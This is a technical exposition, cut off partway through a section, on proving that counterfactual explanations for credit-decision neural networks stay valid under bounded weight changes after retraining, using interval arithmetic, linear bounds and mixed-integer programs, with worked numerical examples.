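# Certifying predictions and counterfactual explanations against model retraining

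## Retraining, counterfactual explanations and equally accurate models

Certification against retraining proves that a model's decision about a person will stay the same across every later version of the model in a stated set, including versions not yet trained. Most of the work concerns counterfactual explanations, which are changed versions of a person's input that the model would decide the other way. The person receives one as advice on what to change. Following this advice takes time, and owners update their models in the meantime.

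Suppose a 30-year-old asks a bank for £15,000 over 24 months. The bank's neural network scores her application too low, so the bank refuses, but says it would have approved £10,000 on the same terms. She finds the other £5,000 elsewhere and applies for £10,000 some months later. By then the bank has retrained its network, and the new one rejects her application. Leofante (2023), in *Robust Explainable AI*, used these figures in a lecture to illustrate a dilemma. The bank can honour its old advice, which newer data may contradict, or drop it and upset the customer who followed it.

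When Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, they recognised that retraining could invalidate the advice. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They suggested that a lender might freeze the model for each person it advises, or promise by contract to accept anyone who meets the stated terms within a fixed period. Either remedy would protect the applicant at the lender's cost, and the lender may have retrained because the old model was approving bad loans. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, make much the same objection to a blanket promise. They propose that the bank give only advice that every plausible successor of its current model would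 accept. The bank then never has to honour advice that its new model rejects, but only if that model is one of the plausible successors.

### The nearest acceptable input

Here, a classifier is a function f that takes a person's features x (age, amount, duration) and returns a score between 0 and 1. The bank sets a threshold, usually 0.5, and accepts the person when f(x) ≥ 0.5. The decision boundary is the set of inputs that score exactly 0.5.

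A feed-forward ReLU network computes the score in layers. Each hidden unit multiplies every number from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. That last step, max(0, z), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Write W_i for the weights into layer i, b_i for its biases and h_0 for the input x. Then

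h_i = max(0, W_i h_(i−1) + b_i).

The output unit computes one more weighted sum, z, and maps it to the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function. This function equals 0.5 at z = 0, so acceptance means z ≥ 0. The weights and biases together are the model's parameters, θ. Even a small network, with 20 input features and two hidden layers of 32 units, has 1,761 parameters.

The standard counterfactual explanation is the input x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.5. An explanation is valid for a model if the model gives it the desired decision. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much it typically varies in the data, and add up the results. A given change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies more. Summing the changes also favours counterfactuals that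 alter few features, which are easier to explain to a customer.

This definition places the recommended input at the decision boundary. The score of a ReLU network varies continuously with the input, so if an acceptable input scores 0.6, a slightly nearer one towards the applicant's original position still scores above 0.5. The nearest acceptable input therefore scores exactly 0.5, and practical searches stop just past the boundary. When Wachter and colleagues searched for inputs that a diabetes-risk model would score at 0.5, the examples they printed scored 0.51. Any retraining that moves the boundary slightly in the wrong direction will invalidate such advice.

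Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) prove in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* that advice requiring smaller changes has a higher expected chance of failing after a model update. They assume that the update shifts the boundary by a random amount that averages zero, and that advice requiring larger changes lands further past the boundary on average, so a larger shift is needed to invalidate it. They also analyse a linear model whose boundary shifts in parallel by a distance s. If the search for advice has the same chance of stopping at every step, the distances past the boundary follow an exponential distribution with rate ρ, and a share 1 − e^(−ρs) of the advice falls between the old and new boundaries and so fails.

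The assumption that advice requiring larger changes is more robust is the weak point, since an applicant can move a long way and still stop just past the decision boundary. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) compared methods on four tabular datasets, including a plain nearest-neighbour baseline. The baseline moved people as far as the methods designed for robustness did, yet on three of the four datasets its advice remained valid after model changes 12 to 18 percentage points less often. The margin past the boundary protects the applicant, and distance from her starting point is only a rough proxy for that margin.

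### What can happen between the advice and the second application

Retraining here means any update that changes a model's weights but not its architecture (its layers and units). The term covers quite different events.

Fine-tuning usually changes a model less than other kinds of retraining. It resumes training from the current weights on a batch of new cases and stops before the weights have changed much. A bank that trains from scratch discards the old weights and starts from random ones. It may have good reason to, because the population has changed or someone has corrected errors in the records. Rawal and colleagues studied both kinds of change, along with differences between regions.

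Even when the data are identical, the outcome still depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separate three of these elements: the starting weights, the order in which training presents the data, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to keep the network from relying on any one of them. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one element in each pool, and each element produced networks that disagreed about some cases.

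European data protection law lets people have their data removed, so a lender may have to update its model without those records. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, searched for the records whose removal most harms the advice given to other people, and found that deleting as few as two could invalidate up to 95 per cent of it. Their analysis of linear models indicates that these are unusual records that the model fits badly and whose labels strongly affect the weights. The 95 per cent figure is a worst case because they chose the records to do the most harm. When Kostrzewa and Zięba deleted between 1 and 10 per cent of the training records at random, the retrained networks changed under 2 per cent of decisions on test data. This figure is also lower because test cases lie throughout the input space,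 while advice lies near the decision boundary, where a small shift does the most damage.

In the same benchmark, adding new records, up to a fifth of the original training set's size, changed 2.2 per cent of test decisions on average. Using a new random seed for the starting weights, with everything else fixed, changed 4.6 per cent, and retraining on a random resample of the original data changed 4.9 per cent. The seed carries no information about anybody's creditworthiness, yet changing it altered more than twice as many decisions as adding records did. The runs with added records reused the old seed, so a bank that gathers new data and also draws a new seed gets both effects.

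### Models of equal accuracy

That the seed matters so much points to something more general than retraining. Model multiplicity is the existence of several models of similar accuracy that decide some individual cases differently. The statistician Leo Breiman described it in 2001 under the name of the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Later authors made it precise. Let L(θ) be the loss of the model with parameters θ, a measure of its average error, and let θ_best be the parameters with the lowest loss in the class of models under consideration. The Rashomon set contains every θ for which

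L(θ) ≤ L(θ_best) + ε.

The tolerance ε is a choice, and Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give a drop of 1 to 3 per cent in accuracy as typical. They also point out that developers produce sets of similarly accurate models without meaning to, whenever they try several seeds or training settings and keep only one result. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, showed how widely such models can disagree: they found a competing model, with accuracy within 1 per cent of the best, that reversed the prediction for 17 per cent of individuals.

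Apicella and colleagues say that computing the exact Rashomon set of a neural network is generally intractable. They use an empirical substitute, the near-best networks from a pool they have trained, which leaves out any that their training procedure doesn't reach.

Multiplicity and retraining can feel the same to an applicant. When a bank retrains on the same data with a new seed, it often just swaps one member of the Rashomon set for another, and either network could have been the one in use when she applied. But multiplicity and retraining can involve different sets of models. A small change to the weights can lower accuracy enough to take a network out of the Rashomon set. Two networks can also be equally accurate, or even make identical decisions, with very different weights. For example, exchanging two hidden units along with all their connections rearranges the weights but leaves the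 network's function unchanged. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) therefore covers only changes to the weights of one given model and leaves multiplicity and data deletion to other work. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) makes a similar distinction, tracing arbitrary decisions to the Rashomon set and, separately, to variation in the training data or the learning procedure.

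### Testing some models, or proving something about all of them

The bank could test whether its advice will last by retraining the network a few times and checking whether the advice still works on the new versions. Most published evaluations did roughly this, and Kostrzewa and Zięba report that many used a single changed model per dataset. Such a test can easily miss a weakness. If the advice fails on one in twenty of the models that the bank might train, a test on ten independently retrained models will find no failures about 60 per cent of the time.

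The weights are real numbers, so even a narrow range of permitted changes contains infinitely many models, and retraining can never test them all. A proof avoids this problem by establishing limits on the score that hold for every model in the range. If the lowest possible score is at least 0.5, the advice is certified, meaning that every model in the range accepts it.

A proof covers only the models in its own set, whereas even a crude test with retrained models samples the event that the applicant faces. When Kostrzewa and Zięba changed weights at random within narrow limits, 0.95 per cent of test decisions changed, the lowest figure for any kind of change they tried and about a fifth of the figure for retraining on resampled data. They conclude that guarantees for bounded weight changes reveal little about retraining. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a certificate must hold for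 the worst combination of changes within the limits and the experiment drew typical ones. Still, it is a good reason not to read "every model in the set" as "every model the bank might train". The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) presents the method alongside an alternative that treats validity as a probability over the randomness of retraining.

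The limits come from interval arithmetic, which is ordinary arithmetic on ranges. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of an end of one with an end of the other. Jiang and colleagues illustrate their method on a toy network in which one hidden unit subtracts the second input from the first, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. On the input (2.1, 2) its sum is 0.1. If each weight can move by up to 0.1, the first product becomes [0.9, 1.1] × 2.1 = [1.89, 2.31] and the second becomes [−1.1, −0.9] × 2 = [−2.2, −1.8], so their sum is [−0.31, 0.51]. This calculation covers every permitted pair of weights with four multiplications and two additions, and it shows that a small update could turn the positive sum negative.

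Networks with intervals for weights predate this use. In *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, first presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020) wanted to verify networks that control physical systems, such as aircraft collision avoidance systems. Verification takes more computation as the number of units grows, so they merged groups of units and gave each merged connection an interval to represent all the weights it replaced. Because one unit now replaces several, the range from the smallest of those weights to the largest is too narrow, so they multiply it by the number of units merged at the sending end. For example, weights of 7, 8, 10 and 11 between two pairs of units become the interval [14, 22]. They proved that the resulting interval neural network can produce every output of the original, and possibly more.

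Jiang and colleagues at Imperial College London (2022 preprint, AAAI 2023) kept the intervals but did not merge any of the network's units. Each interval holds the values that one weight might take after retraining. In their example, a bank knows from experience how far its weights tend to move, sets the intervals to match, and gives applicants only advice proven to hold for all weights within those intervals. If a later update moves a weight outside its interval, the bank can detect this by comparing the old and new weights, and will know that its proof no longer covers applicants who return after following the earlier advice.

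## What the certificate says: one decision for every model in a box of weights

To prove something about every model near the present one, a lender first needs a measure of how near two models are. Jiang and colleagues measure this in the parameters. List the model's parameters as θ = (θ_1, …, θ_n). If a second model has the same architecture and parameters θ′, the p-distance between the two is

d_p(θ, θ′) = (|θ_1 − θ′_1|^p + … + |θ_n − θ′_n|^p)^(1/p).

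With p = 1, this distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the parameters. With p = 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance, and with p = ∞, it is the largest change to any one parameter. Suppose one model computes −x_1 + x_2 before applying the logistic function, and another computes 0.8x_1 + x_2. The first weight differs by 1.8 and the second not at all, so the distance is 1.8 whether p is 1, 2 or ∞. These certificates never cover a change of architecture, because a model with an extra hidden unit has more parameters than the original and the distance between them is undefined.

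### From small shifts to a box

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, reasoned that a lender who updates a model regularly will probably change it only a little each time. They proposed either setting a lower and an upper limit on the change to each parameter or limiting the p-norm of the whole change. Jiang and colleagues adopted the second option, so their set of plausible shifts, Δ, contains every parameter change for which d_p(θ, θ′) ≤ δ.

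Here, "plausible" refers only to the size of the shift. The definition doesn't require the shifted model to perform well, and Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, point out that models in such a set may perform very differently from the original on the data. A model that no bank would deploy can therefore prevent certification. Retraining can also produce a model outside the set. When Kostrzewa and Zięba tested explanations certified over a small set, the explanations remained valid on 97.9 to 99.2 per cent of the retrained and redesigned networks. They attribute this to their retraining procedures and warn that another procedure could invalidate many of the same explanations without contradicting the certificate.

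The weight box is simpler than Δ. It contains every θ′ whose parameters all satisfy

θ_i − δ ≤ θ′_i ≤ θ_i + δ.

The box contains every plausible shift because if the terms |θ_i − θ′_i|^p add up to at most δ^p, no single term can exceed δ^p, so no parameter has moved by more than δ. Jiang and colleagues state this for every p from 0 to ∞, but it fails at p = 0. The "distance" is then, by convention, the number of parameters that have changed, so a single weight could move by a million and the distance would still be 1.

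For p = ∞ the box and the set are identical, because both conditions limit the largest single change to δ. For smaller p the box is too large. At one of its corners every parameter has moved by the full δ, and the straight-line distance from the centre is

√(n × δ²) = δ√n.

For a network with 10,000 weights, the corners of the box are 100δ from its center when p = 2 and 10,000δ when p = 1, while the set for either p stops at δ. If every model in the box accepts an input, so does every model in the smaller set. But a failure over the box doesn't show whether the smaller set also fails, since the models that reject the input may all lie near the corners.

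### Three verdicts

A single model gives an input one score. A box of models gives it a range of scores, from a lowest value l to a highest value u, which an interval network with the same layers and units can represent. Jiang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If l ≥ 0.5, every model in the box accepts the input: certified yes.
- If u < 0.5, every model refuses it: certified no.
- If l < 0.5 ≤ u, the verdict is undecided.

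In *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023) instead define the verdicts using the weighted sum z, with 0 as the threshold.

What "undecided" means depends on how l and u were computed. If they are the exact extremes, the box contains at least one model that accepts the input and at least one that refuses it. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether a neural network's box contains such a pair is NP-complete, so exact methods are unlikely to scale to large networks. Faster methods compute sound bounds, ranges that are sure to contain every true output but may be too wide. An undecided verdict from these methods may result only from that extra width. In either case, the verdict does not predict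 that the retrained model will refuse the applicant.

In 2022 Jiang and colleagues used only two outcomes: the box either gives the input class c or it doesn't. The second outcome includes both certain refusals and open cases. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether advice has passed, because both count as failures, but it would matter to a lender who wanted to tell applicants how firm their refusals are.

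A counterfactual explanation x′ is Δ-robust if its verdict is certified yes. Marzari and colleagues define Δ-robustness without an interval network, requiring that every shift in Δ leave x′ accepted. The two definitions agree when p = ∞ and the ranges are exact, but they can disagree when p = 2, because the box then contains models that Δ does not. The term is easy to confuse with "δ-robust", with a lowercase delta, which *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) defines differently. An explanation is δ-robust if, with probability at least δ, a randomly drawn changed model classifies it as the original model did, so it may fail on some of the models.

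### Certifying the refusal as well as the advice

Two inputs matter to a refused applicant: the application she made, x, and the one she has been advised to make, x′. A certified yes for x′ means every model in the box would approve the advised application. A certified no for x means every model in the box would have refused the original one. Each certificate requires a separate calculation, and either calculation can succeed when the other fails.

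At first, Jiang and colleagues' search procedure returned an explanation only if the original decision on x was certified over the set of shifts. They called such a set "sound" for x. They argued that once a shift changes the decision on x, the robustness of the explanation "becomes vacuous". The explanation contrasts an application that fails with one that succeeds, and that contrast disappears if a new model accepts both.

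In 2024 Jiang and colleagues split the definition in two. A Δ-robust explanation now needs only the certified yes for x′, while a strictly Δ-robust one also needs the certified no for x. They say the weaker form may be more practical, since many applications do not need the check on x. Upadhyay and colleagues, Jiang, Lan and colleagues, and Marzari and colleagues all omit that check. In their 2024 survey, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues note that some other definitions require the original decision to stay the same.

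Whether a lender may drop the check depends on what the explanation is for. If it serves as advice, an applicant who reaches x′ gets the loan from every model in the box. Some of her effort was unnecessary if the new model would also have accepted her original application, but the advice still holds. The strict form is the right one if the explanation is meant to account for the refusal, perhaps because she wants to contest it, since it then matters whether the refusal itself survives a small change of weights.

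Requiring the check also creates a practical problem. The check involves only x, so if it fails, no choice of x′ can make it pass. At a given radius, the applicants who fail it tend to be those whose scores are just below the threshold. They may need to change least, but under the 2022 rule they would receive no certified advice. A lender could give advice without requiring the check and still run it for information. If the range is exact and the refusal is undecided, some model within δ of the one in use would have approved the applicant as she was.

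### Logistic regression, where the range is exact

For logistic regression, which amounts to a network with no hidden layers, a few lines of algebra give the exact range. Let θ now stand for the feature weights alone and b for the bias. The score before the logistic function is

z = θ·x + b = θ_1x_1 + … + θ_mx_m + b.

Let each weight θ_i change by e_i and the bias by e_0, where every change lies between −δ and δ. The score then changes by e_1x_1 + … + e_mx_m + e_0. The term e_ix_i is lowest when e_i has size δ and the opposite sign to x_i, which makes the term −δ|x_i|. The bias can subtract another δ. Each parameter appears in only one term and the box lets them all move independently, so a single model reaches all these minima at once. The lowest score is therefore

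z_min = θ·x + b − δ(‖x‖_1 + 1),

where ‖x‖_1 = |x_1| + … + |x_m|. The highest score has a plus sign in front of δ. If the model has no bias, the 1 disappears. Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, prove the corresponding fact about the worst model, which moves every weight by the full radius against the sign of its feature. They treat the bias as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, and this accounts for the 1 in the formula.

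The verdict is certified yes exactly when θ·x + b ≥ δ(‖x‖_1 + 1). For an accepted input, solving for δ gives the largest radius at which the certificate holds:

δ_max = (θ·x + b) / (‖x‖_1 + 1).

Jiang and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a logistic regression that has weights (−1, 1), no bias and a radius of 0.1. The model refuses the input (0.7, 0.5), and they consider two counterfactuals, both of which raise the second feature. The formula gives these results:

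| Input | Present score z | Range of z over the box | Range after the logistic function | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.5) | −0.2 | −0.32 to −0.08 | 0.421 to 0.480 | certified no |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | −0.14 to 0.14 | 0.465 to 0.535 | undecided |
| (0.7, 0.86) | 0.16 | 0.004 to 0.316 | 0.501 to 0.578 | certified yes |

The middle row differs from the published version, which gives a range of 0.45 to 0.53 and assigns the input to class 0, a refusal. This contradicts the paper's definition, under which a refusal is certified only if the whole range is below 0.5. The box contains a model with weights (−1.1, 0.9), which gives the input a score of −0.14 and refuses it, and a model with weights (−0.9, 1.1), which gives it a score of 0.14 and accepts it. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion that (0.7, 0.7) is not Δ-robust. The last counterfactual is strictly Δ-robust, because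 the original refusal is also certified.

Certified advice requires a larger change. To satisfy the present model, the applicant must raise her second feature by 0.2. To satisfy every model in the box, she must raise it by 78 per cent more than that, or 0.356, to about 0.856. She could instead lower her first feature, by 0.2 for the present model or by about 0.291, to 0.409, for every model in the box. The certified change is smaller for the first feature because lowering a positive feature reduces ‖x‖_1 and with it the margin that the certificate requires. The smallest change that satisfies the present model may therefore not be the smallest when the advice must be certified.

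The verdict also depends on whether the model has a bias. If the example model has a bias of 0 that can move by up to 0.1, as the weights can, the lowest score for (0.7, 0.86) becomes 0.16 − 0.1 × 2.56 = −0.096. The published counterfactual then no longer passes, even though adding a bias of 0 doesn't change the present model's decisions.

Units matter for a similar reason. If income enters the model in pounds, an applicant who earns £30,000 needs a margin of 30,000δ for that feature alone. If it enters in thousands of pounds, she needs 30δ. If the bank switches from pounds to thousands of pounds and multiplies the income weight by 1,000, its present decisions stay the same, but a box of the same radius around the new weights contains different models. The zero point also matters. If every feature is measured from its average, an applicant who is average in every feature has ‖x‖_1 = 0 and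 needs a margin of only δ, for the bias. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the features are scaled and centred.

Logistic regression also shows how much the choice of p costs. For p = 2, the worst model spreads its change over all the parameters in proportion to the features they multiply, and the score falls by

δ√(‖x‖_2² + 1),

where ‖x‖_2² is the sum of the squared features. Take the input (0.7, 0.82) in the example without a bias. Its score is 0.12. Over the box the score can fall by 0.152, so the verdict is undecided. Over the set for p = 2 it can fall by only 0.108, so every model in that set accepts the input. By Marzari and colleagues' definition with p = 2, this counterfactual is Δ-robust, and a test that uses the box would reject it. The gap widens with the number of features. If m features are all the same size and there is no bias, the box permits √m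 times the fall.

Kyaw and colleagues compared p = 1 with p = ∞ on logistic regressions for two sets of loan data. Their measure, the price of advice, combines the loss on the worst model in the set with a weighted cost of the changes asked of the applicant. At equal radii, the optimal price was between 14 and 210 per cent higher for p = ∞, but the set for p = 1 lies inside the box, so its lower price comes with a weaker guarantee. They also argue that for every finite p the worst model changes a single weight. This is true for p = 1 but not for p = 2, where spreading the change over several weights does more damage, so their proof that the algorithm finds the best advice works only for p = 1.

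### More than two classes

A lender may sort applications into three classes: approve, refer to a human underwriter, and refuse. The network then computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Over a box, the score for each class c has a range, from l_c to u_c. The verdict is class c if l_c ≥ u_k for every other class k, meaning that the lowest score for c is at least as high as the highest score for any other class. If no class meets this condition, the verdict is undecided. A counterfactual is Δ-robust for its target class if the verdict on it is that class. It is strictly Δ-robust if, in addition, the verdict on the original input is its original class. With three classes, the verdict can be undecided even when no model in the box approves the application, because some models may refer it while others refuse it.

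Jiang and colleagues give a three-class example with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and a radius of 0.05 on the weights. In the original network the hidden units copy the inputs, provided these are positive, to give h_1 and h_2. The class scores are h_1 − h_2, 0.5h_2 and h_2 − h_1. The input (2, 2) belongs to the second class, and the proposed counterfactual for the first class is (3, 1). Interval arithmetic gives these ranges:

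| Input | First class | Second class | Third class | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | −0.60 to 0.60 | 0.70 to 1.32 | −0.60 to 0.60 | second class |
| (3, 1) | 1.40 to 2.60 | 0.20 to 0.82 | −2.60 to −1.40 | first class |

The counterfactual is therefore strictly Δ-robust. These are raw scores, before softmax converts them to probabilities. The paper instead prints ranges of probabilities, which are not sound bounds. For the first class at (2, 2), it gives 0.114 to 0.322, but some weights in the box produce a probability of 0.091. A class's probability depends on all three scores, and the printed range misses models in which the first and third scores move in opposite directions. The error doesn't change the verdicts, because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

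Comparing separate ranges is a little too cautious. At (3, 1), the first class's lowest score exceeds the second's highest by 1.40 − 0.82 = 0.58. But the first class's lowest score requires h_1 = 2.8, while the second's highest requires h_1 = 3.2, and no single model has both. In any one model, the first class leads by at least 0.60. The difference is tiny here, but in a deeper network such incompatible extremes can accumulate from layer to layer.

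## Computing the range of outputs over all the weights

Three methods can turn a weight box into a range of scores. Interval bound propagation computes a range for each unit in turn, from the input to the output. Linear bounds also record how the output depends on earlier units, so opposing effects can cancel. The third method finds the worst model in the box by solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some yes-or-no variables.

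The toy network of Jiang and colleagues, one of whose hidden units served earlier to illustrate interval arithmetic, is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

h_0 = max(0, x_0 − x_1), h_1 = max(0, x_1 − x_0)

y_0 = h_0, y_1 = h_1

The output y_0 is the score for approval and y_1 is the score for refusal, so the bank approves when y_0 is higher. The network has no biases. The radius is again 0.1, so weights of 1 can lie anywhere in [0.9, 1.1] and weights of −1 anywhere in [−1.1, −0.9]. The connections from h_1 to y_0 and from h_0 to y_1 exist but currently have a weight of zero, so their weights can lie anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1].

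An applicant at (1, 2) scores 0 for approval and 1 for refusal. The bank is considering advising her to move to (2.1, 2) or (2.6, 2). The current network approves both.

### Interval bound propagation

The calculation starts with the hidden units. As in logistic regression, each weighted sum stays within δ(|x_0| + |x_1|) of its current value. At (2.1, 2) this margin is 0.41, so the sum entering h_0 ranges from −0.31 to 0.51, as before, and the sum entering h_1 ranges from −0.51 to 0.31. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to both ends of each range gives 0 to 0.51 for h_0 and 0 to 0.31 for h_1.

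In the next layer, both factors of each product are intervals. Hidden values are never negative, so the lowest product always uses the lowest weight. If that weight is positive, it multiplies the lowest hidden value, and if it is negative, it multiplies the highest. The highest product follows the mirror-image rule. For the approval score this gives

lowest y_0 = 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 0.31 = −0.031

highest y_0 = 1.1 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.592.

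The refusal score y_1 ranges from −0.051 to 0.392. The two ranges overlap, so the verdict is undecided. In this case, the box does contain a model that refuses the applicant. Its first-layer weights lower h_0 to 0 and raise h_1 to 0.31, and its second layer is the same as the present model's.

At (2.6, 2) the margin is 0.46. The sum entering h_0 ranges from 0.14 to 1.06, and the sum entering h_1 is always negative, so h_1 is 0 in every model. The approval score ranges from 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126 to 1.1 × 1.06 = 1.166, and the refusal score, y_1, ranges from −0.106 to 0.106. Since 0.126 is greater than 0.106, this advice is certified. The refusal score varies only because of a connection whose weight is zero in the present network, so if the box held zero weights fixed, y_1 would be 0 in every model.

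Software usually handles a whole layer at once, with matrices. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, use a rule that describes each interval by its centre c and its radius r. Any weight in the interval is c_w + e, with e no larger than r_w in size, and any incoming value is c_h + f, with f no larger than r_h. Their product is

c_w c_h + c_w f + e c_h + e f,

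so it must lie in the range

c_w c_h ± (|c_w| r_h + r_w |c_h| + r_w r_h).

For a layer, this takes four ordinary matrix multiplications. The resulting range is sound but can be too wide. At (2.6, 2), the weight from h_0 to y_0 has centre 1 and radius 0.1, and h_0 has centre 0.6 and radius 0.46. The rule gives their product as 0.6 ± 0.566, or 0.034 to 1.166. The upper end is right, but the lower end should be 0.126. By this calculation the refusal score can reach 0.106, so the certificate is lost, even though no model in the box refuses the applicant.

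When both intervals are positive, the lower end is always too low by 2 r_w r_h, which is 0.092 here. In a ReLU network, the mirror-image rule above avoids this error with the same amount of computation. It finds the lower ends by multiplying the positive entries of the lowest weight matrix by the lowest hidden values and the negative entries by the highest, then adding the results. The upper ends take two more multiplications. Wicker and colleagues need the more general rule because they also propagate derivatives, which can be negative.

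When the products are exact, so are the ranges of y_0 and y_1, and the same is true for any network with one hidden layer and a fixed input. No two hidden units share a weight, so a single model can bring all of them to the required ends of their ranges, and each output weight enters the score only once. Jiang and colleagues' 2022 experiments used a MILP to compute the ranges, but their networks had one hidden layer and one output, so one interval pass would have given the same answer when checking a given explanation.

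A second hidden layer changes this, because its units all depend on the same first-layer values. Suppose we replace the example network's output layer with two hidden units that each copy h_0, followed by an output that subtracts the second copy from the first. The present network then always outputs 0. At (2.6, 2), interval propagation gives each copy a range of 0.126 to 1.166. It then pairs the lowest value of one copy with the highest value of the other, so the output ranges from −1.169 to 1.169. No model can produce that pairing, since both copies come from the same h_0. Each route multiplies h_0 by something between 0.81 and 1.21, so the output can never exceed (1.21 − 0.81) × 1.06 = 0.424 in size, and the computed range is nearly three times too wide.

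This loss can compound with depth. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an extreme example for networks that update an internal state as they read a long text. In the example, a two-dimensional state rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks by a factor of about 0.85 at each step. A box with horizontal and vertical sides must widen by a factor of 1.2 at each step to contain the rotated set. After ten steps, the distance between any two states has fallen to less than a fifth of what it was, while the box is six times as wide. Here the inputs are uncertain rather than the weights, but in both cases the bounds loosen because a separate range for each number leaves out how the numbers vary together.

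### Linear bounds

Linear bounds delay the point at which numbers replace expressions. The best-known method is CROWN, which dates from 2018 and was designed for networks with fixed weights and uncertain inputs. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the sum z entering a unit is always positive, the unit's value is simply z, and if z is always negative, the value is 0. If z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line is

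u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is 0 at l and equals u at u. The lower line can be 0 or z, or any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. For h_0 at (2.1, 2), the upper line is 0.62(z + 0.31). The line is furthest from the true value at z = 0, where it gives 0.19 and ReLU gives 0.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each hidden unit with its upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. This gives an expression in the units of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until only the inputs remain. It adds up effects that reach the output by different routes before using any range in the calculation. With fixed weights, the two copies of h_0 would have coefficients of 1 and −1 and cancel completely.

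*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) extends CROWN to interval weights to work out what an attacker could achieve by tampering with training data. The method finds an interval for each weight that contains every value the tampering could produce, then bounds the network's outputs over those intervals. With interval weights, CROWN's coefficients are intervals too. In the copying example, the coefficient of h_0 is [0.81, 1.21] along one route and [−1.21, −0.81] along the other, so the total is [−0.4, 0.4].

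This coefficient could be positive or negative, so neither of the unit's two lines is sure to give a bound. Sosnin and colleagues then replace the lines for that unit with its numerical range. Multiplying the coefficient's interval [−0.4, 0.4] by the unit's range, 0.14 to 1.06, gives −0.424 to 0.424, which is exact. Uncertain signs are common in a weight box because any weight smaller in size than δ, including zero, can become either positive or negative.

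The printed formulas for this step contain an error. They set the slope of an uncertain unit to zero and then multiply its numerical bound by that slope, which removes the unit's contribution. In the original example at (2.6, 2), they would give 0 as the highest refusal score, although some model in the box reaches 0.106. The correct formulas add the numerical bound to the sum separately.

Linear bounds are not always tighter than interval propagation. At (2.6, 2), h_0 is always positive, so working backwards from y_0 gives x_0 a coefficient of [0.81, 1.21] and x_1 a coefficient of [−1.21, −0.81]. Inserting the input gives

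lowest y_0 = 0.81 × 2.6 − 1.21 × 2 = −0.314

and a highest value of 1.526, whereas interval propagation found 0.126 to 1.166. The lower end uses 0.9 for the weight from h_0 to y_0 where it multiplies x_0, and 1.1 for the same weight where it multiplies x_1. No single model can have both. With intervals, the order of multiplication affects the answer. Interval propagation multiplies from the input forwards and so uses this weight only once.

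Sosnin and colleagues compared the two methods on networks that predict household electricity use. Linear bounds did better on deeper networks, while interval propagation sometimes did better on shallow, wide ones. In their other experiments they computed both and kept the tighter bound at each end, which is safe because both are sound. For a fixed input, the backward pass can also stop at the first hidden layer and use the ranges there, which are exact. Stopping there also prevents the first-layer weights from appearing twice.

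The extra precision of linear bounds takes more computation. Interval propagation takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. For a network with m layers of n units, its computation grows in proportion to mn², while that of linear bounds grows in proportion to m²n³. Doubling the width multiplies the computation by four for interval propagation and by eight for linear bounds.

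### The mixed-integer program

A MILP solver can find the exact extremes. Jiang and colleagues adapted the encoding that Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal had developed for interval neural networks. Each hidden unit has a variable v for its value and a variable ξ that is 0 if the unit is on and 1 if it is off. Let v_1, v_2, … be the values in the layer before, W_1, W_2, … the present weights and B the bias. The constraints are

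v ≥ 0

v ≤ M(1 − ξ)

v ≥ (W_1 − δ)v_1 + (W_2 − δ)v_2 + … + (B − δ)

v ≤ (W_1 + δ)v_1 + (W_2 + δ)v_2 + … + (B + δ) + Mξ.

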